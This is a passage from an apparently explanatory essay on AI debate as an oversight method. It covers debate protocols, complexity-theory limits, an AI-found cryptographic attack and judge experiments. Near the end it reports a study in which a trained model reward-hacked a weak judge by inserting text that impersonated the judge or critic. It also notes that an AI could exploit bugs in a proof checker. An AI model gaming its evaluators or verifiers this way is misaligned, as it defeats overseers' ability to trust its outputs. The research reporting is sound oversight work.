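The result also relies on a fairly weak kind of equilibrium, called a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses the best response. His best response can depend on her strategy in complicated ways. The proof constructs it with a procedure that repeatedly compares his probabilities with the truth, which would take exponential computing power. The proof therefore shows that a reasonably small program for Bob exists, but training would have to find that program some other way. The bound on the program's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. That factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims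 and more than 10⁸⁹ for 99, so Alice could split each claim into only a few parts at a time.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train debaters with this protocol. They used a language model with about a billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about long passages, with stronger models standing in for the human judge. The debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou argue that small scale isn't the whole explanation, because gradual training may never reach a strategy that is best at equilibrium, which is the same gap as in the proof. But their result is weak evidence about stronger systems, because before training their estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability.

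*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explained the original version to other alignment researchers. One reader asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the two are supposed to be the same model, or similar ones, and that the result wouldn't hold if Alice were much stronger.

Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. The protocol didn't solve the examples she and Christiano had started with, because it rejects honest arguments in which every step has to be true. She hoped, in part, that such cases are rare. She thought it plausible that her recipe for building obfuscated arguments fails for some claims, and that the honest debaters in her experiments could have used independent lines of evidence more.

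### A random check

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems:

1. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and answers each one. Under a rule that everyone agreed on in advance, her answers must imply her answer to the original claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately.
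3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, favouring the ones that matter most, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
4. After d levels, a person judges the last sub-claim, and Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

Suppose a social-science claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on it support it. If Alice cites 66 of them as support and the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17, because at most 49 can support it. Checking one of her citations at random therefore has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26 per cent) of finding an error. If she cited two-thirds of a very large number of papers, the minimum chance would be about 1 in 4. If she cites only 50 of the 99, one error could reverse the conclusion, and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive to errors.

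The ρ in the definition of stability is a measure of sensitivity called fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total of the weights is ρ. When Alice cites 66 papers, any such set includes at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 each is enough, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If Alice's errors reverse the conclusion and Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking one she answered wrongly.

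| Papers out of 99 that Alice cites | Fewest she must be wrong about if the claim is false | Chance that one check finds an error | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

Bob only has to know how the conclusion depends on the papers, not whether any paper is sound, so Alice gains nothing by hiding an error where he can't find it. His method works against any strategy she uses, and if Alice is honest and has a stable argument, she wins whatever Bob does. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both, the best choice however the other side plays.

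The guarantee is also worst-case, since it applies to each question separately. The new protocol showed that an average-case analysis wasn't necessary, contrary to the belief stated in the July revision of prover-estimator debate, which all four authors had also worked on.

### A million debates

Bob's chance of catching an error shrinks with each level. If ρ is 4 and the argument has ten levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 4¹⁰ chance of catching a lying Alice, or about one in a million. Catching her reliably takes a few million debates. Checking all 99 sub-claims at every level would take 99¹⁰ checks, or about 9 × 10¹⁹. At a thousand checks a second, each million takes about 17 minutes, and checking every sub-claim would take almost three billion years.

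Whether this is practical depends on who does the checking. If Bob can predict people's answers accurately, he and Alice can run the debates between themselves and show the judge only a sub-claim that Alice seems to have answered wrongly. The debates then take mostly computer time. If a person had to spend five minutes judging the last sub-claim of each debate, a million debates would take more than 40 years of full-time work. Training also requires many debates, because Alice learns that lying is a bad strategy only from the rare ones in which Bob catches her.

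The improvement is also much smaller than the step from P to PSPACE. Theorists usually let the number of levels grow with the logarithm of the input size, in which case checking everything and checking at random both take polynomial time. The new protocol therefore replaces a large power of n with a smaller one, without moving debate into a higher complexity class.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. When every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability at least 95 per cent must ask at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions about human judgement, where d is the number of levels. For ρ = 4 and d = 10, that is about 940,000. The proof treats Bob and the judge as one checker that can see the whole tree of sub-claims. If this checker asks far fewer questions, there is some set of answers that would reverse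 the conclusion and that it will probably miss, so it will tend to reach the same verdict whether the claim is true or false.

Li and colleagues conclude that theorists must relax the black-box model to make further progress. This conflicts with the rule of thumb that a result must relativise to be relevant to human judges. Li and colleagues doubt that the box could be opened completely, because that would mean reading the code that implements a person's judgement. It might help to assume only that a person's judgements follow patterns. For example, an expert who rejects a survey method in one paper will probably reject it in others, so one answer might settle 60 papers. The lower bound doesn't allow for such patterns, because each answer from a black box could be anything.

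### Which real arguments are stable

Li and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement. They think people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at each step and could fail if one piece of evidence changed. This seems right for an argument that rests on a majority of 50 papers to 49, which a careful reader wouldn't trust much.

Some sound conclusions do depend on a single fact, however. Suppose the congestion charge is lawful only if the city owns a certain road. A single property deed could then overturn the recommendation, however good the traffic evidence is. The formal definition handles this case well. If the recommendation requires both ownership of the road and the support of 66 papers out of 99, ρ rises only from 3.9 to 4.9, because Bob can devote about a fifth of his checks to the deed. A conclusion that depends only on one fact has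 a ρ of 1, the lowest possible value.

The protocol has trouble with conclusions with many such weak points. Suppose the charge will work only if 50 separate legal, technical and financial conditions all hold. Then ρ is 50, and Bob can't check any one of them often. The informal warning about fragile arguments is therefore too broad. A low ρ means that if Alice has made an error, Bob can find it with a few random checks, but it doesn't protect the council from a judge who misreads the deed.

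Stability also makes it easier to defend criticism than reassurance. To show that a scheme has a fatal defect, Alice can name the one condition that fails, and ρ is 1. To show that it has none, she has to defend every condition. People often want such reassurance, for example that a program has no security hole or that an AI system has no hidden goal.

Close decisions are also a problem. If the council requires a 15 per cent cut in traffic and the forecast is 15.2 per cent, small errors in many neighbourhoods could reverse the conclusion. They would be much less likely to do so if the forecast were 25 per cent. So debate may work best where the evidence is clear-cut, but the council needs it less there.

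*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* raises the hope that all relevant problems are either precise, like mathematical proofs, or rest on many pieces of noisy evidence, like most empirical science. Computers could then check the proofs, and debate could handle the rest. The physics arguments in the OpenAI experiments fit neither description. People had to judge each of their dozens of steps, and at many steps a single error could ruin the conclusion. A detailed policy plan can have the same structure. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough for debate to verify.

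Nobody has measured how often stable arguments exist. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that they exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but the proof was for the earlier definition of stability. They also acknowledged that people would need some reason to believe the evidence was independent. Jacob Pfau, who worked on the safety case for debate, suggested testing debaters on questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with only the debaters able to see the proof. Answering requires a sense of which proofs are natural, much as research advice does, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like there. Buhl and colleagues assume in their safety case that the arguments are stable.

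In both protocols, an honest Alice can lose because she has no stable argument. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support a claim, "yes" is the right answer, but Alice would lose if she defended it, and would probably lose if she defended "no" too. The council should therefore treat a loss for Alice as a failure to establish her answer, not as evidence for the opposite one.

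## Asymptotic results and questions of fixed size

Even if the council had two capable debaters and an argument stable enough to check, it would still have one question and forty pages of advice. The complexity classes in the debate theorem, however, describe how work grows as inputs get longer without limit. The inference therefore needs its fifth premise, that asymptotic results bear on questions of fixed size.

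### A program that prints the answer

Any single yes-or-no question has a very fast program that answers it correctly, since either printing "yes" or printing "no" must be right. This is true even if nobody knows which answer is right, as with whether White can force a win from the opening position in chess. A reader commenting on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* gave the example of Fermat's last theorem. A program can print a proof in a fixed number of steps, because the programmer can store the proof in the program. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to find a proof, but none of that work counts towards the program's running time.

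Complexity theorists avoid this triviality by classifying infinite sets of questions. Walter Dean's *Computational Complexity Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of chess on an n-by-n board, where the problem is to decide whether White has a winning strategy from a given position. Theorists have proved that this takes exponential time as n grows. The proof doesn't show whether the ordinary 8-by-8 game is easy or hard.

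Running time alone can't measure the difficulty of a finite set of questions. Stockmeyer and Meyer, in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity*, point out that a machine with a built-in table of answers could reply as soon as it had read the input. To measure the difficulty of questions of a fixed size, one also has to count the size of the machine.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, imagines such a table for the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation. If no conversation is longer than 10²⁰ bits, a finite table could list a suitable reply at every point in every possible conversation, though it would be far too big to fit in the observable universe. Aaronson therefore asks how the resources needed to pass the test grow with the length of the conversation. He admits that it may not make sense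 to consider arbitrarily long conversations, because people can only converse for so long. The council's question also has no natural series of sizes.

### Scaling limits and resource limits

In a comment, Rohin Shah compared small satisfiability problems with multiplying a trillion numbers. He was replying to people who took literally the assumption that a person can solve every problem in P. His general point was that "complexity classes impose scaling limits; humans have resource limits".

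Satisfiability is NP-complete and multiplication is in P, but a person can solve a small satisfiability problem much faster than a very large multiplication. To satisfy a formula with nine clauses of three parts each, a person has to make at least one part of each clause true. There are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to choose one part from each clause. Checking them all for conflicts at ten seconds each would take about seven working days, and the person would usually finish much sooner because most such formulas are easy to satisfy. Multiplying a trillion numbers at one per second would take about 32,000 years.

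So a councillor may be unable to do a judge's task before the vote even if the task has been proved to be in P, and the council's staff may be able to solve their instance of a problem that is NP-hard in general. Another reader of the same post gave an example in which AI helps although the problem was always in P. In the example, nobody has written a good program for estimating the efficiency of a wind turbine design, so people ask an AI system, which helps by being the first to find a fast method and then running it.

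### Polynomial and feasible

The custom of treating polynomial time as practical dates from 1965, when Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds separately proposed it. According to the Cobham-Edmonds thesis, a problem is feasible exactly when it is in P. Dean's entry lists several objections, including two about fixed sizes. Under the thesis, some methods that are far too slow to use count as feasible, and some very fast ones count as infeasible. The table uses running times from the entry, with n² for comparison.

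| Running time | Feasible under the thesis? | Steps when n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| n² | Yes | One million |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n | Yes | About 10³⁰⁴ |
| n¹⁰⁰⁰ | Yes | 10³⁰⁰⁰ |
| 2 to the power 0.000001n | No | About 1 |

The last method is exponential, but it beats the n² method on every input between 2 and about 51 million symbols long.

The usual defence is that such running times rarely occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when people can solve a problem for all the cases they care about, they have typically found a polynomial-time algorithm. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) adds that the problems known to need a very high power of n are artificial ones that theorists constructed to be slow. For problems of real interest, the power tends to be low or to fall over time. The paper's first example is linear programming, finding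 the best plan under a set of linear constraints. The first polynomial-time method took about n⁴ steps, apart from a factor for the length of the numbers, and was too slow to use. The best current method takes about n^2.38. For n = 1,000, that reduces the count from a trillion steps to about 14 million.

Ladha and colleagues describe this argument as empirical and accept that "feasible" has no single meaning. In property testing, where a program examines only a small sample of its input, specialists consider even reading the whole input infeasible. A councillor with 40 pages to read and 10,000 pages of supporting data is in much the same position.

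An early argument from growth rates to practice also depended on the constants. In 1956, Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about a machine that would search for proofs of up to n symbols. If it needed only K × n or even K × n² steps, a mathematician could choose a very large n and, if the machine found no proof, would have no reason to think about the question further. Aaronson explains that allowing any fixed power of n turns Gödel's question into P versus NP. But Gödel's conclusion would not follow if K were 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and a proof that P = NP might not rule out a K that large.

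Aaronson lists the fixed-size objection first among four common criticisms of complexity theory. He says that two of the others, about worst-case inputs and narrow models of computers, have become much less accurate since the 1980s, but he doesn't say this about the fixed-size objection. He replies that all scientific theories are approximate, and that people who reject the conclusions of the best available theory should explain why. For example, someone who doubts that quantum computers will ever be useful has to predict that quantum mechanics will fail, that ordinary computers will turn out to have equally fast algorithms, or that the constant overheads of quantum machines will always cancel their advantage. Complexity theory doesn't settle which of these predictions is right.

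This is a good reason not to dismiss the theory, but it doesn't show that any particular result works at a particular size. For debate, putting numbers into the proof often settles this. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater needs about 20 million steps for a program of a million steps, and the judge answers one question, which seems practical. The version for judges whose answers vary is almost as good asymptotically, but it needs about 20 million human answers. *Galactic Algorithms* (Lipton, 2010) named algorithms "galactic" if they have wonderful asymptotic behaviour but nobody ever runs them. The second version is galactic in this sense until someone improves the constant in its published proof.

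### Complexity and the limits of useful AI

Some writers have used growth rates to argue that AI can't get far ahead of people. Ramez Naam, for instance, argued that progress will slow down if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level. In that case, an AI system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70 per cent as intelligent as the system that designed it.

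In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern questions every step of the general argument that computational complexity will limit AI to small effects. According to that argument, most tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to hard complexity classes, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals and gains only slightly greater rewards. Gwern replies that an agent can accept an approximate answer, specialise in the instances it meets, buy more computers or change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that sees badly can work well if someone puts barcodes on the floor. Gwern adds that small advantages can compound or decide who wins a contest.

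Gwern also points out that complexity classes ignore constant factors, and that good code and specialised hardware can make a program many times faster. In the same amount of time, a machine a million times faster can handle inputs a thousand times longer if the method takes n² steps, but only about 20 symbols longer if it takes 2ⁿ steps. The argument from constant factors is therefore strong for polynomial methods but weak for exponential ones, where Gwern's case relies more on approximation.

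Board games are the best evidence that approximate solutions can be good enough. Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, argued that people who work on computationally hard problems would always have work, and mentioned chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes so far. Gwern replies that chess and Go are hard in the sense Myhrvold meant, and that computers have already beaten people at both. The programs can win without playing perfectly because they only have to play better than their opponents.

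Gwern's argument about what AI systems can do also matters for supervision. An AI system could be far more capable than its judges even if both could solve only problems in P, because the system might be faster, know more or use better approximations. Judges would then need help for reasons that complexity classes leave out. The classes can still be a useful guide. In the discussion of *Complexity no Bar to AI* on the online forum LessWrong, one reader called computational complexity a decent heuristic, especially the average-case complexity of finding an approximate answer. For example, if sorting a list of n items takes about n log n steps, there is good reason to expect it to be easy.

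### Translating AI reasoning into human-sized steps

Doubly-efficient debate requires a transcript that people could judge one step at a time, and critics object that an AI system's reasoning may not break down into such steps. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving answer with the extended Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. They argue that human judgement and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, so a version of that reasoning made of human-sized steps should be longer by at most a polynomial factor. They conclude that anyone who accepts the thesis must give up the strongest form of the objection.

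They concede that a weaker form of it survives. Suppose the system reaches its answer in 10⁴ steps and the human-sized version takes the cube of that, a trillion (10¹²). At a thousand steps per second, a debater could write out the system's own steps in ten seconds, but the human-sized version would take almost 32 years. The judge would still check only one step, but Alice would have to write the whole transcript and Bob would have to search it. Cubic slowdowns do occur, and Dean's entry mentions a proof that a Turing machine can simulate a simplified model of an ordinary computer with cubic overhead.

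A polynomial bound restricts how the slowdown grows as computations get longer, but any fixed slowdown in a single computation is compatible with some polynomial. The council therefore can't use the thesis to determine whether a human-sized version of its adviser's reasoning would fill 400 pages or 400 billion.

Checking a computation also differs from checking an argument. A neural network's output comes from a long series of additions and multiplications, and a person could in principle check each one. That would confirm that the network outputs "yes" to the question about the congestion charge, but not whether the charge would reduce traffic. To check that, each step has to be a claim about drivers and roads that a person can assess, and the thesis doesn't guarantee that the computation can be translated into such claims.

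Brown-Cohen and Irving hoped to avoid writing out the long version by expanding only the disputed step. In the example, each of the 10⁴ steps corresponds to about 10⁸ human-sized ones. If Bob can say which step is wrong, Alice has to write out only about 10⁸ steps instead of 10¹², and further layers would reduce the number again. But obfuscated arguments cause trouble here, because Bob may know that some step is wrong without knowing which.

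They explored a partial remedy in which Bob sets test questions whose answers he already knows. In the example with the 617-digit number, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. He could then catch her claiming knowledge she doesn't have. A reader objected that Alice could say she didn't know. The reply was that that answer would count against her only if the test question were about as hard as the original, and that nobody had found a useful way to formalise this similarity in difficulty.

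### A bound for formulas of 610 symbols

In at least one case, theorists have proved that a problem is infeasible at an ordinary size. Stockmeyer and Meyer studied a formal language for statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them, such as "every nonempty finite set has a largest member". They proved that a circuit would need more than 10¹²⁵ gates to correctly tell whether each sentence of up to 610 symbols, about the length of a short paragraph, is true or false. Each gate performs one logical operation on two bits. By their estimate, the known universe could hold at most 10¹²⁵ tightly packed protons.

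The proof starts from the fact that there are far more functions from n bits to a yes-or-no answer than there are small circuits, so some functions need enormous circuits. A fairly short sentence in the language can describe one of these functions and state that its value on a given input is "yes". A circuit that could judge all such sentences could therefore compute the function, so it can't be small. Allowing the circuit to use randomness and be wrong up to a third of the time hardly helps, since the same bound then holds for sentences of 614 symbols.

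The result was already in Stockmeyer's 1974 doctoral thesis, but when the two published it in a journal in 2002, they knew of no other like it. They also reported that the best known lower bounds on unrestricted circuits for problems in NP were about 3n gates. A sentence of 610 symbols takes 3,660 bits, so a bound of 3n would be about 11,000 gates, which is trivial for a computer.

Their theorem therefore refutes the claim that complexity theory can never give results about fixed sizes, but it provides little support for the inference. It concerns one circuit that must give the right answer for every sentence up to a certain length, whereas a trivial circuit can do so for any single sentence. It also shows that answers are hard to find, but not that they are easy to check. The general problem is so far beyond NP that some true sentences have no short proofs.

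### The HAWK signature scheme

Cryptographers need claims about fixed sizes because their users have keys of a fixed length. They study concrete security, which is the amount of work an attacker would need to break a system with a particular key size. Brown-Cohen and Irving hope that debate protocols will do for training AI systems what cryptographic protocols do for computer security, with guarantees that are provable under clear assumptions and match how the systems behave in practice.

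HAWK is an example of what such assumptions can rest on. It is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack, made public in July 2026. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. A researcher with a background in theoretical computer science gave the model occasional guidance, but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography.

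The attack uses a hidden symmetry in the lattice, or regular grid of points, on which HAWK is based. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could find such a symmetry efficiently could attack the scheme, but had left open whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Mythos Preview found one. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, this cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps per second, that would take less than five minutes instead of about 585 years. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the competition on 29 July.

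The discovery changed almost nothing asymptotically, because the best known attack on HAWK still takes exponential time. But a user who had relied on the figure of 2⁶⁴ would have been wrong by a factor of about 67 million. Doubling the key size would restore the old level of security, although Anthropic notes that this would remove many of HAWK's attractions.

That figure was the amount of computation the best known attack needed. It wasn't a theorem, so confidence in it depended on experts' judgement that nobody would find a much better attack. Judging whether a line of attack is promising is a fuzzy task. When two copies of the AI model worked together on the key idea for the HAWK attack, the first rejected it as infeasible before the second made it work. SIKE, another candidate for the new standards, fared even worse when researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop.

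Any argument for scalable oversight that depends on a problem being too hard for an AI system at a particular size has the same weakness. But many guarantees about checking don't depend on that assumption. For example, the odds that 60 random checks would catch a false conclusion in the caffeine review follow from simple counting, so no discovery about algorithms could change them.

### Gaps people have observed

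Defenders of the inference can also point to cases where checking was easier than finding. One commenter who argued with Wentworth said that people's confidence in checking comes from experience. AI research now provides clear examples. Each is a single result of fixed size, so neither P ≠ NP nor any growth rate matters.

| Result | Finding it | Checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | Mathematicians had sought a proof of the original hypothesis since 1859 | A computer checks 17.4 million lines of formal proof |
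| Attack on HAWK | About 60 hours, including the model's own tests | Run the attack and see whether it recovers the key |
| Faster attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher | One week | Two researchers spent nearly a month |

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised version of it in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years to distil the proof's ideas and explain them in their own terms. But people can know that the theorem is true without understanding the 17.4 million lines of the proof, as long as they understand the theorem's statement and trust the checker.

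When Aaronson wrote, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean proof, while several without one had been retracted. He also warned that Lean has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI system could almost certainly exploit its remaining problems to prove something false. The difference in retractions so far comes from systems that were trying to prove true theorems, and a checker needs to be more reliable when a system is looking for bugs in it.

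The AES result is evidence in the other direction. AES is the most widely used cipher of its type, and its standard 128-bit version scrambles each message in ten rounds. Mythos Preview made the best attack of its kind on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. Nobody can test the attack by running it, because it needs about 2¹⁰⁵ encrypted messages, so the researchers, who weren't experts in cryptography, had to learn the field and follow the argument themselves. The model also found an attack on a weakened version of another cipher, LEA. Anthropic is much more confident in that attack because researchers can choose a random key and watch it recover the key within hours.

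Even in cryptography, where everyone agrees what counts as breaking a cipher, checking was faster than finding only when a computer could do the check. When people had to read the argument, checking it took them about four times as long as the model had taken to find it. The council can have a computer check the sums in its revenue table, but most of its forty pages are an argument it has to read.

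## Experiments on judgement tasks

Researchers don't need a theorem to test whether debate helps people judge an argument. They choose a question with a known answer, let people or AI systems argue about it in front of a judge who knows less, and count how often the judge is right. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. In most of these experiments, the adviser has to defend the wrong answer about half the time.

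### Judges who can't see the text

In the best-known early successes, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues asked people questions about a story that only the debaters could read, though the debaters could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate between two people, compared with 74 per cent after a consultancy with a single adviser. Zhang and colleagues note that judges in the consultancies often made mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked the same kind of question with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had no help.

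Debate helps less when the judge can see all the information the debaters have. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on such tasks in mathematics, code, logic and other subjects, and debate didn't consistently beat the judge answering alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest that some of the gains in earlier experiments came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, not from better checking.

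The 2018 debate theorem is about a judge who can read the whole question and lacks only the computing power to answer it. Experiments in which the judge sees everything are therefore a closer test of the theorem than experiments in which the judge needs help finding evidence, though a council with 10,000 pages of supporting data would welcome such help.

### People judging scientific claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, citing scientific sources, and the judge could question them. The table shows how often judges were right before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

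| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% before, 70.1% after | 61.4% before, 60.0% after |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% before, 71.1% after | 63.4% before, 55.9% after |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% before, 69.0% after | 59.3% before, 64.3% after |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven percentage points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. The gap between debate and consultancy was much larger for the mainstream group, mainly because consultancy lowered their accuracy. Among sceptics the gap was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

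Debate's advantage over consultancy depends on how often a lone adviser would be wrong. The published breakdown implies that judges were right about 84 per cent of the time when the consultant defended the correct answer, and about 37 per cent of the time when it defended the wrong one. If judges responded the same way to an adviser who was right 70 per cent of the time, consultancy would do as well as debate, and with a more accurate adviser it would outperform debate. Debate is most useful to a council that can't tell whether its adviser is honest, which is also the situation soundness guarantees are meant for.

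Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Judges in the debate group chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate with three short turns a side, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while accuracy in the consultancy group fell slightly, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

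A coin toss would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the final figure for debate is less impressive than the improvement. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 judges, and someone who tossed a coin 92 times would get at least 53 heads about 9 per cent of the time. The experiment is good evidence that debate can move people away from a mistaken first impression, but much weaker evidence that they could tell true statements from false ones afterwards.

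Pooling the judges' votes helped. Small groups were right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3 per cent, a difference of about two groups out of 72. Judges who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61.3 per cent for all judges, but only about a quarter of judgements were that confident. When judges discussed the question with each other after the debate, their accuracy hardly changed.

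### When a critic helps a weaker model

Elasky and colleagues tested AI judges that could see both the problem and the proposed answer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract logic puzzles, all with answers that a computer could check. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debates, a critic (another copy of the stronger model) could agree or disagree. The consultancies had no critic, and the proposer didn't have to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

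Their score gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. With three of the five pairs of models, the score was 14 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, although one of these gains fell to 7 points with simpler instructions. With the other two pairs, debate made no measurable difference. When debate helped, it did so mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers.

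Elasky and colleagues found that the pairs that succeeded were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the unsuccessful pairs, judges did much less checking once a critic joined in, and treated its opinion as testimony to summarise. The judge in the debate theorem always carries out the final check, so the theorem doesn't cover a judge who only reports that the critic disagreed. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that the pattern extends to fuzzier tasks.

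Carro and colleagues showed their debates to AI judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The larger models' training data probably included most of the facts, so the debates gave them little new information.

Carro and colleagues also put AI judges on panels, after instructing some of them to hold a false belief about the subject. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges gave up a right answer during discussion 16.5 per cent of the time, but switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned personalities, they gave up a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and switched to the right one 27.8 per cent of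 the time. This fits the theory that a panel corrects mistakes only if its members don't share them, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of mixing models from that of mixing personalities.

### Advisers who try to agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told two AI systems with different answers to look for the exact point on which they differed, examine the evidence and change their answers if the other side seemed right. They compared this with debate, in which each system argues for its own side, on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions, mostly scientific. They picked questions on which two strong models had given different answers and exactly one was right. Two weaker models served as judges.

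| What the judge had to go on | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate between the two models | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from the two models, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| The collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

After reading the debates, these judges did about as well as if they had chosen at random between the two models' answers, which would have been right half the time. Judges did better when they read two separate arguments that didn't respond to each other.

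But the success of the collaborative method is weak evidence about supervision. The two models reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607 agreements for which Jiang and colleagues report its response. The score therefore mostly measures how often the models persuaded each other of the right answer. A judge that always believed the more accurate model in each pair would have been right slightly more often, about 64.6 per cent of the time. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are reasoning in good faith, the assumption that debate was designed to avoid. They also found that debate did slightly better than collaboration when the judge was stronger.

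### One critique or many turns

Debate needs many turns to reach PSPACE in the 2018 theorem, but experiments have so far found little benefit from extra turns. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, leaving only the proposed answer and one critique, the judges did just as well. An answer followed by one critique corresponds to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which is thought to be far below PSPACE.

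In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning. People, by contrast, can debate for hours and exchange dozens or even hundreds of points. He gave no figures and didn't name an experiment. He concluded that today's tests can't show how debate between superintelligent systems would go, because such systems wouldn't lose accuracy after a few steps. This is fair, but it means that the part of the theorem that depends on many turns has almost no experimental support yet.

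Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found one case in which a further turn helped. When they weakened an AI judge by making it answer in fewer than 50 words without reasoning beforehand, letting the first debater reply to the critic made the judge's verdicts more reliable. The reply made no difference with the ordinary judge.

### Training models to win debates

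Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to debate, but Kenton and colleagues trained a model by rewarding it for convincing a weaker judge that its answers to competition-style mathematics problems were correct. In one version the judge saw only the solution, and in the other it also saw an objection from a critic. The same model played the critic and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

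Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, because the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. By the middle of training, nearly all its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that level. Training directly on the right answers produced 77.3 per cent accuracy. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but the stability matters more, because developers who lack an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

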